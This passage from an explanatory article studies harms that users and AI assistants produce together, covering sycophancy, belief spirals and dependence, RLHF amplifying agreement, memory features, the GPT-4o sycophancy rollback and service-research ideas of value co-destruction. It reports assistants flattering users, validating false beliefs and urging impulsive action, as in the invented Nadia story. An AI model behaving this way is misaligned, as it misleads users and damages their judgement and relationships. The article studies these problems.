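# Harm produced jointly by users and AI assistants

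## What is a harm that user and assistant produce together?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a conversational system built on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. "Assistant" here means everything the user interacts with: the model, its instructions, its memory and its interface. Most discussion of harm from assistants concerns bad outputs, such as false claims or dangerous instructions. But some harms build up over many exchanges, as the user and the assistant respond to each other, and nobody can point to a single message that caused them.

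A joint harm is a harm whose likelihood depends on a particular combination of user and assistant, beyond what each contributes separately. (Researchers who study services have a related term, value co-destruction, for an interaction that leaves at least one party worse off.)

Nadia, an invented user, works in an accounts department and has just missed a promotion. Her manager then leaves her off the invitation to a meeting about a project she has never worked on. On Monday she tells her assistant that she wasn't invited and asks whether that is strange. The assistant replies that it makes sense to feel hurt, that this may be an oversight, and asks if anything similar has happened before. She thinks about it and comes back with four more incidents, including a curt email and a joke she didn't like, and asks for a timeline. The assistant writes an accurate one and adds that a record like this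 can be useful. The next week a friend at work tells her she is reading too much into things. When she tells the assistant, it replies that it is painful to feel dismissed and that she knows her workplace best. By the third week she wants help with a letter to the personnel department accusing her manager of trying to push her out. The assistant drafts a firm, professional letter, and she sends it. She has also stopped having lunch with the friend.

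It is hard to point to a bad reply in Nadia's story. Comforting someone who feels hurt is fine, as is writing a timeline when asked, and many employees need help with a letter like hers. Yet she ends the month with a damaged working relationship, one fewer friend, and a false belief that she holds more firmly than before. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the ethics of assistants that speak in a caring voice, describes cases like this, in which "each response may be defensible" and the harm is in the pattern. Xu, Ji and colleagues also note that an over-agreeable reply is often accurate in its parts but false in what it implies. Every entry in Nadia's timeline is true, but listing the five incidents together suggests that they are connected. Real cases can be much more extreme, like that of the woman in CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed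 up*.

### Why assistants lean towards agreement

Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate a user at the expense of truth or of the user's interests. It includes approving of users' actions as well as agreeing with false statements. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that, across eleven models, assistants affirmed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, including when the users mentioned deceiving or manipulating somebody.

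Part of the explanation is how developers train assistants on human approval. They start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text. They then show people pairs of replies to the same message and ask which is better. They use these choices to fit a second model that scores each reply, so that the larger the gap between two scores, the more likely a person is to prefer the higher-scoring reply. Finally, they adjust the assistant to produce replies that score well, with a penalty for departing too far from the base model. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

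*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses what happens if the people comparing replies like agreement a little too much. In an idealised version of the last step of training, the new probability of a reply is its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here $r$ is the reply's score and $\beta$ is how hard the developers push for high scores. As a hypothetical example, suppose a user states a false belief, the base model goes along with it 30% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting one. The rate of agreement rises to about 54% with $\beta = 1$ and about 76% with $\beta = 2$, so a slight preference among raters can make the assistant agree much more often. If the base model almost always corrects the belief, however, there is little agreement to amplify. In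 the paper's experiments, score gaps that favoured agreement were common, and training for high scores shifted behaviour in every set-up tested.

Approval training is probably not the only cause, though. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested thirteen versions of open models, from base models to released ones, on multiple-choice questions. When a question included someone's claim about the answer, every base model shifted towards that claim, and shifted further for a professor than for an unreliable source. Base models largely kept their answers when the user merely expressed doubt, while every version with further training gave way more often than its base. In Nadia's story, the assistant accepts her account of the manager without question, which looks like the deference found in base models. It also sides with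 her against the friend, which looks closer to the giving way that later training adds. The comparison is loose because these were small models choosing between lettered options.

### How earlier messages shape the next reply

Each time the user writes, the software sends the language model the whole conversation so far, and the model responds to all of it, including the assistant's own earlier replies. By the third week, the conversation contains Nadia's accusation, a neat timeline, some sympathy, and a passage in which the assistant has already taken her side against a doubter, so a firm letter is a natural continuation.

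Many assistants also have a memory feature, which condenses past conversations into notes and supplies them in later ones. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, about 90 queries each, then gave several models context from those conversations before asking the models for personal advice. A memory profile of the user increased over-agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became more agreeable even when the added conversation was synthetic, which suggests that the length of the context may account for some of the effect.

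Condensing a conversation into notes seems to matter too. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) finds more sycophancy in models that use memory systems than in models that read the old conversation, with a substantial increase at the step that extracts the notes. One plausible reason is that notes keep what the user believes and lose the doubts that surrounded it. For example, "she wondered whether her manager was excluding her, and it may have been an oversight" might be shortened to "Manager is excluding her".

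This can develop into a belief spiral or dependence. A belief spiral (often called a delusional spiral) is a run of exchanges in which user and assistant make a false belief progressively stronger. Nadia's month is a mild example. Dependence is reliance on an assistant that a person finds hard to reduce and that displaces their own judgement, skills or relationships. Heavy use alone doesn't qualify, since someone who has an assistant tidy up forty emails a day may lose nothing by it. Nadia would be dependent if she could no longer judge a colleague's remark without checking it with the assistant first, and had let her friendships lapse. Xu and colleagues note that this kind of attachment forms gradually, across conversations, and that people usually experience it as things going well, so waiting for users to complain is a poor way to detect it.

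### Swapping the user, then the assistant

A joint harm can be distinguished from other kinds by replacing the user while keeping the same assistant, then replacing the assistant while keeping the same user, and checking each time whether the harm persists.

Suppose an assistant makes up a drug dose that is ten times too high. Other users would also be hurt if they followed the advice, though a pharmacist would probably notice the error. An assistant that gave the correct dose would not cause this harm. The harm therefore comes from a fault in the assistant and doesn't depend on a particular user.

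Suppose a man deliberately misuses an assistant to write threatening messages to a former partner. The harm would go away with almost any other user, but if only the assistant were replaced, he may well get help from the new one or write the messages himself. The swap test does not isolate deliberate misuse perfectly, because sometimes only one assistant will help, and then the harm does depend on the pairing. We then have to consider intention as well. The man wants to cause harm, whereas Nadia only wanted to understand what was going on at work.

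In Nadia's case, a different user or a different assistant would probably have been enough to prevent the harm. A colleague who was having a better month might have accepted the first reply's suggestion of an oversight and asked the manager. A more candid assistant might have told Nadia, when she brought her list, that all five incidents had ordinary explanations and that her friend was in a better position to judge.

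The test gives only a probable answer for one person, because nobody can rerun Nadia's month to see what would have happened otherwise. Almost any harm also disappears if the replacement is extreme enough, such as a user who never reads the replies. The test becomes exact only when we compare rates of harm across many people and state clearly who and what we are comparing. The invented figures below count harms per 10,000 users over a fixed period.

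| | Candid assistant | Sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 1 | 2 |
| Susceptible user | 10 | 100 |

Start from the ordinary user with the candid assistant, at 1. Making the assistant sycophantic adds 1. Making the user susceptible adds 9. If these effects simply piled up, susceptible users with a sycophantic assistant would suffer 1 + 1 + 9 = 11 harms per 10,000. The table has 100. The difference is the interaction effect, the part of an outcome that appears only when two factors are present together:

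$$100 - 10 - 2 + 1 = 89$$

Epidemiologists use the same calculation for diseases. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) applies it to a study of lung cancer in which the risk per 10,000 people was 11 for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 67 for non-smokers with it, 95 for smokers without it, and 450 for smokers with it. The interaction effect is 299 per 10,000.

VanderWeele and Knol also warn that whether there is an interaction depends on the scale. On a ratio scale, asbestos multiplies the risk by about 6 and smoking by nearly 9, which together would predict some 580 cases. That is more than the 450 observed, so the interaction becomes negative. If two factors both affect an outcome, there must be an interaction on at least one of the two scales. Saying that a harm "depends on the interaction" of user and assistant therefore tells us little unless we also say how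 large the interaction is and how it was measured. The invented table shows an interaction on both scales, since multiplying would predict 20. For decisions about whom to help, VanderWeele and Knol recommend looking at differences, because differences show how many people are affected. In the invented table, replacing the sycophantic assistant with the candid one prevents harm to 90 out of every 10,000 susceptible users and 1 out of every 10,000 ordinary ones.

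How much this matters overall depends on how many users are susceptible. If one in a hundred is, then a million users of the sycophantic assistant suffer 298 harms, of which 198 fall on ordinary users. Most of the harm can therefore fall on ordinary users even when the interaction effect is large.

Xu and colleagues stress that a person's susceptibility comes and goes, and can change within a couple of months if they fall ill, split up with a spouse or are laid off. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), users discussing sycophancy online often found it merely irritating, and thought isolated or unwell people were most at risk of dependence. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61% of the cases called "AI psychosis" at one medical centre involved patients in their first episode of psychosis.

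No one has filled in the table with rates of harm measured in real people. The closest available evidence is a simulation by Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*. They had a language model play 30 users, each with a psychological vulnerability and something they wanted from the conversation, and ran every user against nine chatbots. Another model rated how concerning the chatbots' behaviour was. The ratings depended on the combination of user and chatbot. The two Grok models behaved much like the others with a simulated user who had obsessive-compulsive disorder, but far worse with a manic one. Chatbots were rated less concerning with simulated users who had no vulnerability.

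However, going by the published statistics, the interaction between vulnerability and chatbot accounted for only roughly a third as much variation as vulnerability alone, and less than a fifth as much as the choice of chatbot. The simulated users were also trying to provoke failures, and the ratings measure what the chatbots wrote rather than harm to a person. The results support the claim that combinations matter, but give little reason to think they matter more than how good the assistant is.

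### Causes, blame and remedies

If the interaction is as large as in the invented table, there is no good way to divide the 100 harms into a share due to the user and a share due to the assistant. Ninety of them would not have happened with a candid assistant, and 98 would not have happened with ordinary users. These shares add up to 188% because most of the harms needed both causes, so removing either one prevents them. *The causal pie model* gives a simple example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman: a lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a grid and a power source. Each is fully responsible for the light, so the causes add up to 500%.

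Identifying the causes of a harm also isn't enough to decide which one to act on. *Educational note* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2019) discusses phenylketonuria, a disease that causes intellectual disability and requires both certain genes and a diet high in the amino acid phenylalanine. Nearly everyone eats such a diet, so the genes explain almost all of the difference between people who have the disease and people who don't. Doctors prevent it by changing the diet, because that is the part they can change.

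Identifying a cause of a harm does not settle who is to blame for it. Pearce and Vandenbroucke also give the example of a sexist workplace, where being a woman is technically a cause of a low salary, since the salary would otherwise have been higher. Hardly anyone would conclude that the woman is at fault. Nadia's bad month was a cause of what happened to her in the same sense.

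## What do service researchers mean by value co-destruction?

Marketing researchers spent several years working out how companies and customers produce benefits together before asking what happens when the same kind of interaction leaves somebody worse off. They call this value co-destruction. Most of its vocabulary comes from the earlier work, so it helps to start there.

### Value in use

Service-dominant logic is a marketing theory in which value arises when someone uses a service, through the combined resources of the provider, the customer and others. Stephen Vargo and Robert Lusch, two marketing professors, proposed it in 2004 as an alternative to what they call goods-dominant logic, in which a manufacturer puts value into a product, the price reflects how much, and the customer uses that value up. A piano in a house where nobody plays has a resale price, but in Vargo and Lusch's sense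 it becomes valuable only when someone who can play uses it.

"Value" here means a change in someone's well-being. A service has value for people if using it leaves them better off, and how much better off depends on their own experience and circumstances. For example, one child can love the same piano lessons that make her brother miserable. Vargo and Lusch conclude that a company can't deliver value. It can only make an offer, and the customer has to help create the value.

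The theory also divides resources into operant ones, such as skills and knowledge, which act on other things, and operand ones, such as goods and raw materials, which need somebody to act on them. The piano is operand, while the pianist's technique and the piano builders' craft are operant. Vargo and Lusch give operant resources priority and regard goods mainly as a way of carrying one person's skill to another. *Value co-destruction* (Alexander and Vallström, 2023) recounts how Vargo and Lusch also used the distinction to redescribe customers. Older marketing had treated customers largely as operand resources, targets for a company to work on, but service-dominant logic treats them as mostly operant, with knowledge and skills of their own.

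An AI assistant is harder to classify than a printed guide to employment law as either an operand resource, which people act on, or an operant one, which acts. The guide is operand, since it does nothing until someone reads it. An assistant selects what to mention, words it for the person asking, and changes its reply when they object. Service researchers who study chatbots tend to treat the software as a participant in the service, much like a member of staff.

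Vargo and Lusch revised their claim about the customer's role several times. In 2004 they wrote that the customer is always a co-producer. Critics objected that "producing" is a factory term, and Vargo and Lusch soon changed the word to co-creator. Their 2016 version reads: "Value is cocreated by multiple actors, always including the beneficiary." Co-production is optional and means helping to make what you're buying, for instance by designing your own trainers or assembling a flat-pack bookcase. Co-creation always happens, because even someone who buys a finished bookcase still has to put books on it. They meant the claim as a description of how value comes about, not as advice to involve customers more.

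On this view, the letter that Nadia's assistant drafted had no value, good or bad, in itself. Its value depended on her account of the manager's behaviour, her knowledge of the office and her decision to send it. The same letter might have been very useful to a colleague whose manager really was pushing them out.

### Misused resources

Plé and Chumpitaz Cáceres (2010), in *Not always co‐creation*, thought writers on service-dominant logic were too optimistic because they tended to assume that interactions between companies and customers create value. If an interaction can raise someone's well-being, it can presumably lower it too. They defined value co-destruction as an interaction between service systems that brings about "a decline in at least one of the systems' well-being". A service system can be a person, a company or a larger group of people, technology and other resources.

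They also proposed misuse as a mechanism. A party misuses resources, whether its own or the other party's, when it uses them in a way that is inappropriate or that the other did not expect. Misuse can be accidental, as when a customer misunderstands the instructions, or deliberate, as with vandalism.

Their example is a person who buys a car and doesn't maintain it. The car is useful only if the owner cooperates, for example by having the oil changed. Otherwise it starts to break down, and the owner loses some of the benefit it could have provided. If the owner then blames the manufacturer for the breakdowns, the manufacturer's reputation also suffers, even though it may have built a good car.

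The example also shows that co-destruction is a broader concept than joint harm. Someone who never changes the oil will ruin almost any make of car, so in the swap test from the previous section, the harm depends on the owner and barely on the manufacturer. It still counts as co-destruction because it arises during the use of something a company provided. Showing that a case involves co-destruction therefore doesn't show an interaction effect.

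The word "unexpected" is important here. Plé and Chumpitaz Cáceres recommend that companies reduce the risk of misuse by aligning the two sides' expectations, and that they plan how to recover when misuse happens anyway. This is sensible advice for a car manufacturer, which can print a service schedule and fit a warning light so that owners who didn't know oil needs changing find out. Aligning expectations would have helped Nadia less, because she expected her assistant to be supportive and it was.

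Plé and Chumpitaz Cáceres had no data. Their paper was a conceptual one, and they asked for empirical work to follow.

### Mismatched practices

A year later, Echeverri and Skålén published a different account, based on a study of public transport. They describe co-destruction as something providers and customers do collaboratively, and they look for its source in practices, the shared routines that make up a service, such as greeting a passenger, giving information or charging a fare. A practice goes well when both sides have much the same idea of what to do, what it means and how much it matters, and badly when their ideas don't match.

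In one of Alexander and Vallström's cases, a bus driver who is behind schedule pulls away from a stop while someone is still running to catch the bus. To the passengers already on board, this looks like bad service.

If we explain this case as the misuse of a resource, we have to decide who misused it. Perhaps the driver misused the bus, or perhaps the person running should have left home earlier. An explanation based on practices doesn't require anyone to have misused anything. The driver may think that a late bus should make up time, while the passengers think that a driver who can see someone running should wait. Both are reasonable views of what a bus service is for. The passengers on board think worse of the service even though leaving promptly gets them to work sooner.

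The two accounts suggest different remedies. If the problem is misuse, someone needs better instructions or more skill, but if it is a mismatch, the two sides need to find out that they understand the exchange differently. Something like this mismatch happened when Nadia's assistant told her that she knew her workplace best. A person might say that to anyone out of politeness, but Nadia took it as a judgment on whether her friend was right.

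Researchers still disagree about how co-creation and co-destruction are related. One view is that they are the same practices with different outcomes. In *Value co-creation and co-destruction dynamics in a service system*, Vartiainen, Li and Tuunanen argue that the two have different root causes but occur together and affect each other. They studied geocaching, a game in which players hide containers outdoors for others to find by GPS. They read discussion forums and interviewed players, looking for complaints, errors and conflicts, and identified eight practices in which value was either created or destroyed. For example, a well-designed hiding place attracts many visitors, who enjoy it but wear away the path. The damage then prompts new guidelines on where players may hide containers, which can improve the game.

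The game involves landowners and members of the public as well as players, so an exchange that two people enjoy can harm a third. The same can happen with an assistant. Nadia's manager never used the assistant but received the letter. Plé and Chumpitaz Cáceres's definition of co-destruction covers the manager only if we count the manager as part of the service system.

### Worse off than what?

The meaning of co-destruction has shifted over time. Echeverri and Skålén counted 34 papers centred on the term between 1999 and 2018, and found the field fragmented. Alexander and Vallström sort the uses into roughly three groups. Some researchers mean a good experience that failed to happen. Others mean a bad effect on someone's feelings, relationships or well-being. A third group means an exchange whose costs match or exceed its benefits.

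Different baselines can give different answers about the same event. Suppose a traveller expects an airline's chatbot to refund a £200 ticket, but after half an hour she has no refund. Compared with what she expected, she has lost £200 and half an hour. Compared with her position before the chat, she has lost half an hour and is somewhat annoyed. If her only alternative was to spend fifty minutes on hold for the same result, the chatbot has saved her twenty minutes.

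Alexander and Vallström object to the first of these comparisons, arguing that nobody can destroy value that never existed. There are other objections to the concept, but even for people who accept the term, a study of disappointed expectations measures something different from a study of people who ended up worse off than they would otherwise have been. Only the second kind of study can show what an assistant caused, and most of the chatbot research is closer to the first.

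### Misintegration and non-integration

In the car example, a customer mishandles what a company provided. In *Studying customers’ resource integration by service employees in interactional value co-creation*, Plé (2016) instead examined how employees handle what customers provide. Drawing on earlier research into customer participation, Plé identified twelve types of resource that customers may contribute and set out nine propositions about what employees do with them.

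Staff can integrate a customer's resource, which means putting it to proper use. They can also fail to integrate it, or misintegrate it, and either can be deliberate or accidental. Suppose a customer tells a travel agent that she uses a wheelchair. An agent who integrates this information books a hotel with a step-free entrance. An agent who forgets to pass it on has failed to integrate it, and she arrives to find a flight of stairs. An agent who acts on it by cancelling the city tour she was looking forward to, assuming she couldn't manage it, has misintegrated it and left her worse off.

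Resource misintegration means combining or applying resources such as time, knowledge or trust in a way that lowers someone's well-being. If we treat Nadia's assistant as the employee, both problems appear in her month. It set aside the doubts her friend had raised when she told it about them, which is close to non-integration. It used the five incidents she supplied, but in a list that made them look connected.

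The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Giving an employee more information about the customer may help with non-integration if the employee never received that information. It would not help the agent who cancelled the tour, who might misapply the extra information too.

In *Value co-destruction*, Laud, Bove and colleagues (2019) treat misintegration as the trigger of co-destruction. They systematically reviewed the literature and identified ten ways in which misintegration appears, which they regard as evidence or early warnings that someone's well-being may be about to suffer. In their framework, co-destruction unfolds over time, so people can interrupt it. The affected person draws on their own resources and on support from others, either in advance to prevent the loss or afterwards to recover from it.

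A warning sign helps only if someone can see it. The wheelchair user will notice the stairs straight away, but she may not find out about the cancelled tour until the second day of the holiday. She would never find out about it if the agent had left it off a list of suggestions.

### How a loss spreads

*The value co-destruction process*, an earlier study by the marketing researcher Anne Smith (2013), examines the process from the customer's side, using customers' accounts of dealings with organisations that went wrong. Smith analysed these accounts with conservation of resources theory, a psychological theory of stress. According to the theory, people try to keep and build up the things they value, including possessions, time, energy, self-esteem and relationships. Losing these things, or being threatened with their loss, causes stress, and a loss generally affects people more than a gain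 of the same size.

Smith separates primary losses from secondary ones, which come from trying to deal with the primary losses. If a shop delivers a washing machine that doesn't work, the customer's primary losses are the use of some money and a supply of clean shirts. Her losses are secondary when she then spends three lunch breaks on the phone, loses her temper with someone who didn't deserve it, and feels embarrassed for the rest of the day.

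One loss can also lead to another. Dealing with a problem takes time, energy and patience, which leaves a person less able to deal with the next one. This is known as a loss spiral in conservation of resources theory. The theory also suggests why people with little to spare may end up much worse off than others after the same bad encounter. A customer with savings and a free afternoon can buy another machine and argue about the refund later.

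Eventually customers try to feel better, often in ways that harm the firm, such as complaining, taking their business elsewhere or warning their friends. The firm therefore bears part of the loss, which is a major reason Smith calls the process *co*-destruction even when the firm's mistake started it. In the example of the neglected car, the customer made the first mistake, but the result was also an angry customer and a damaged company.

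A loss spiral is different from a belief spiral. The customer with the broken washing machine knows that something has gone wrong. Nadia's month somewhat resembles a loss spiral, though, because when she stopped having lunch with her friend, she lost the person best placed to talk her out of sending the letter. She then went back to the assistant for more help instead of complaining to the company behind it, so to the company she would have looked like a satisfied user.

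### What customers say about chatbots

Castillo, Canhoto and Said (2021), in *The dark side of AI-powered service interactions*, applied these ideas to customer-service chatbots. They interviewed 27 users to find out what leads to failed interactions. They identified five antecedents, which they call authenticity issues, cognition challenges, affective issues, functionality issues and integration conflicts.

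*Computer says no*, Brunel University London's summary of the study for the public, describes these in everyday terms. Authenticity issues arise when customers can't tell whether they are writing to a person, often because the chatbot has a human name, and feel fooled. Cognition challenges are misunderstandings, such as when a chatbot asks too many questions or gives the same answer to different questions. The affective problem is that the chatbot lacks empathy and carries on as before when a customer is angry or stressed. Functionality issues are limits on what the chatbot can do, usually with anything complicated. Integration conflicts occur when a customer gives up on the chatbot, asks for a human and can't get one.

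Some of these look like ordinary defects. A chatbot that can't process refunds will fail everyone who wants one, however they phrase the request. Misunderstandings seem more likely to depend on both sides, since a customer who has learned to type "change flight date" may succeed where one who writes three paragraphs about a sick aunt does not. We can't tell from the interviews how often this happens, because nobody compared how both kinds of customer fared with the same chatbot.

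The customers accepted some responsibility but mostly blamed the company for misusing resources. As Smith's theory would lead us to expect, many customers who couldn't get past the chatbot ended the chat, dropped the company or complained on social media, according to the university's summary. Others may turn to the telephone, which costs the company more and can cancel out the savings that led it to install a chatbot.

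These interviews predate ChatGPT and concern chatbots with a narrow range, which matters most for the affective problem. The customers in 2021 were upset because the software failed to acknowledge how they felt. Nadia's assistant began by acknowledging how she felt and kept doing so for three weeks. A company that used the interviews to design a modern assistant would make it warmer, which might help with some failures but would not help with hers.

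### Who gets the blame

Castillo, Canhoto and Said then asked what makes customers blame one side more than the other. Their 2021 conference paper, *Service Failures in Co-created, AI-powered Service Encounters*, distinguishes three settings. In conscious co-creation, the customer knowingly chooses to deal with a chatbot. In forced co-creation, the company offers no alternative. In deceptive co-creation, the customer thinks the chatbot is a person.

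The researchers expected each setting to affect blame differently. They divided blame into judgements about who caused the failure, whether that party could have prevented it, and whether it is likely to happen again. They proposed that customers' expectations link the setting to blame, because what customers expect of a service affects how they judge its failure. The paper proposed an experiment and had no results.

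Castillo (2022), a doctoral thesis, later reported results for part of the plan. Castillo found all three settings in customers' own descriptions, under slightly different names, but tested only the coercive one by experiment. The two experiments had 315 and 324 American participants, who used a chatbot that the researchers had programmed for the purpose. Half had to use it, while the other half were offered an apparent choice between the chatbot and another way of contacting the company.

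When the chatbot failed, people who had to use it blamed the company more. They were more likely to think that the company could have prevented the failure and that it would happen again. The experience also fell further short of their expectations, which explained at least part of the difference in blame. The published version, *When AI-chatbots disappoint* (Castillo, Canhoto and Said, 2024), adds that the strength of the effect depended on the type and severity of the failure.

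This is stronger evidence than the interviews provide, because the researchers decided who had a choice and who didn't. But it is evidence about blame, and customers' opinions on who was responsible are a poor guide to how much each side contributed. Whether customers had a choice changed how much they blamed the company, even though having a choice doesn't improve a chatbot's answers. The 27 interviewees in the earlier study, who mostly blamed the provider, may have been right, but some of that blame could reflect annoyance at having been sent to a chatbot at all.

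Castillo's experiments did not test the deceptive setting. That setting might have been the most relevant to current assistants, since a chatbot that passes for a person encourages a kind of trust that a menu of options does not.

### Airlines, travel plans and generative assistants

*Chatbots in Airlines* (2026), the largest of these chatbot studies, analyses 1,500 user reviews and 5,300 other texts to find out how airline chatbots contribute to dissatisfaction. The dominant themes are poor service, inadequate technology, a lack of empathy and unreliable information. The paper explains dissatisfaction partly by a gap between what customers expected and what they got, and traces it to software that is opaque, unfeeling and rigid.

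These findings overlap considerably with the 2021 interviews. Lack of empathy and technical limitations appear in both, despite the five-year gap and very different methods, so they are probably common complaints about customer-service chatbots rather than peculiarities of 27 people. Unreliable information is a more notable addition, because a traveller may act on a wrong answer about baggage or connections before discovering the error.

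The paper ends with three design principles: chatbots should respond to the customer's emotional state, hand over to a human when necessary, and keep track of the context so that customers needn't repeat themselves. These all seem right for an airline. Handing over to a human is hard to arrange for a general-purpose assistant, because there is usually no colleague to take over. Keeping track of context also has a drawback. In the study by Jain and colleagues, a memory profile of the user made several models more likely to agree with that user when giving personal advice.

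This literature has begun to include studies of generative assistants, which compose new text in reply to almost anything. Bui, Filimonau and Sezerel (2025), in *Exploring value co-creation and co-destruction between consumers & generative artificial intelligence (GAI)*, used mixed methods to study people who use ChatGPT for travel. The main benefits users saw were help with planning and time saved. ChatGPT is much more capable than an airline's chatbot, but these users still have a definite task and will probably find out within a few weeks whether the advice was good. If ChatGPT wrongly lists a museum as open on Mondays, they will find it closed when they arrive. People get no such clear correction when they have a wrong idea about why their manager left them out of a meeting.

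Wang, Ren and colleagues come closer to joint harm in *How Perceived Fit Shapes Value Co-Creation and Co-Destruction in Intelligent Customer Service*. They start from the observation that automated customer service leaves some users better off and others worse off, and examine whether this is associated with the fit between what a user needs and what the system can do. They also consider whether it depends on users' confidence in their own digital skills. A system may suit one customer's problem and not another's, so predicting the outcome requires considering both the system and the customer. But the study concerns fit as users perceive it, and people whose problem has just been solved are likely to say that the system suited them.

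### The customers who don't complain

Most of this evidence comes from starting with failures and working backwards to find what preceded them. This helps identify what can go wrong, but it is poorly suited to measuring how much each factor matters. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 chats with a chatbot fail, and the chatbot misunderstood the customer in 60 of those 100. Misunderstanding looks like the main cause, but whether it is depends on how often it also occurred in the 900 chats that went well, which nobody has examined.

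| | Misunderstandings among the 900 successful chats | Failure rate after a misunderstanding | Failure rate without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstandings are rare in successful chats | 90 | 40% | 5% |
| Misunderstandings are common in successful chats | 450 | 12% | 8% |

In the first row, a misunderstanding makes failure about eight times as likely. In the second, customers usually clear up the misunderstanding, so it makes only a modest difference. The 100 failed chats are the same in both rows, so we couldn't learn which row is correct by studying them further. To estimate an interaction effect, we would also need failure rates for different kinds of customer with different kinds of chatbot. Collecting 6,800 records instead of 27 interviews makes the list of complaints more reliable but doesn't provide any failure rates.

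The samples also miss some of the people harmed. A customer whose refund never arrives knows that the service has failed, and may write a review or agree to an interview. People whose assistant has gradually talked them into something false, with their help, don't see a failure and may rate the assistant highly. On the day Nadia sent her letter, she would have told an interviewer that the assistant had been a great help. To find people like her, researchers have to start with the conversations themselves or with a sample of all users.

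## How do a user and an assistant reinforce a false belief?

Two feedback loops can strengthen a false belief. The fast loop runs within a conversation or across a few weeks of conversations. The assistant's replies make the user more confident, and the user's more confident messages draw more supportive replies. The slow loop runs from one version of the assistant to the next. Users approve of replies that agree with them, and developers use that approval to train later models.

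Researchers have worked out mathematically how these loops could operate under certain assumptions, and have observed some of the steps in experiments with people. The claim that the fast loop causes delusions in patients is still a clinical hypothesis.

### The fast loop

The user first voices a belief, perhaps only as a suspicion. Nadia asked whether it was strange that her manager hadn't invited her to a meeting. The assistant then finds support for the belief or frames the facts to fit it. It can do this without lying, and in Nadia's case a list of five true incidents was enough. The user takes the reply as independent evidence. Nadia felt she had a second opinion, although the assistant knew nothing about her office except what she had told it. The user's next message is therefore more confident, and the assistant responds to that one too.

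The assistant's part in this may not depend entirely on a tendency to please, as Yao and colleagues' tests of base models suggested. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models often adopt a claim whether or not it is presented as the user's own belief, and that when a seemingly reliable source contradicts the user, they side with the source more often than with the user. So an assistant may be treating what it reads as information about the world. That is usually sensible, for example when someone planning a trip tells it their travel dates.

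If so, Nadia and the assistant are making a similar mistake. The assistant treats her suspicion as information about her manager, and she treats its agreement as further information, even though the suspicion and the agreement are both based only on her impressions.

A small calculation shows how quickly this can add up. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose Nadia starts out thinking it 10% likely that her manager is trying to push her out, which is odds of 1 to 9. She also assumes that the assistant would agree with her two thirds of the time if she were right and one third of the time if she were wrong. Agreement is then twice as likely if she is right, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, each agreement doubles her odds. After five agreements, the odds are 32 to 9:

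$$\frac{1}{9} \times 2^5 = \frac{32}{9}, \qquad \frac{32}{32+9} \approx 78\%$$

Her confidence rises from 10% to 18%, 31%, 47%, 64% and finally 78%. Her arithmetic is correct, and her only error is her assumption about the assistant. If it would have agreed with her whether or not she was right, its five agreements should have left her confidence at 10%.

### The slow loop and GPT-4o

The clearest public example of the slow loop is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI monitored early usage over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring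 the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

During training, OpenAI scores the model's replies with several reward signals, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

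Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI first tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no launch test for sycophancy and relied on the users' response. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A satisfied user like Nadia would have misled the company in the same way, because she had no way to give feedback a month later.

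Thumbs-up data may be especially prone to this problem because the person who rates the reply is always the person who wrote the message. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. For roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. When the researchers generated several replies and kept the one with the highest score, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others. They conjecture that the bias will be stronger when the person who wrote the message also rates the reply, because someone who holds a misconception will tend to prefer replies that agree with it.

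*Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises experiments suggesting that sycophantic replies also increase people's trust in an assistant and their preference for it.

The GPT-4o episode shows only one cycle of the loop, though, and the account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so nobody outside it can tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. The update was so obnoxious that OpenAI withdrew it within a week. A smaller shift towards agreement might have gone unnoticed and influenced the feedback for the next model.

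### A perfectly rational user

It is tempting to think that belief spirals happen only to people who reason badly. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this idea by simulating a user who applies Bayes' rule perfectly. She wants to know which of two statements is true, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous, and initially gives each a 50% chance. Each round of conversation has four steps:

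1. The user voices one of the two opinions. The more strongly she believes it, the more likely she is to voice it, so if she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
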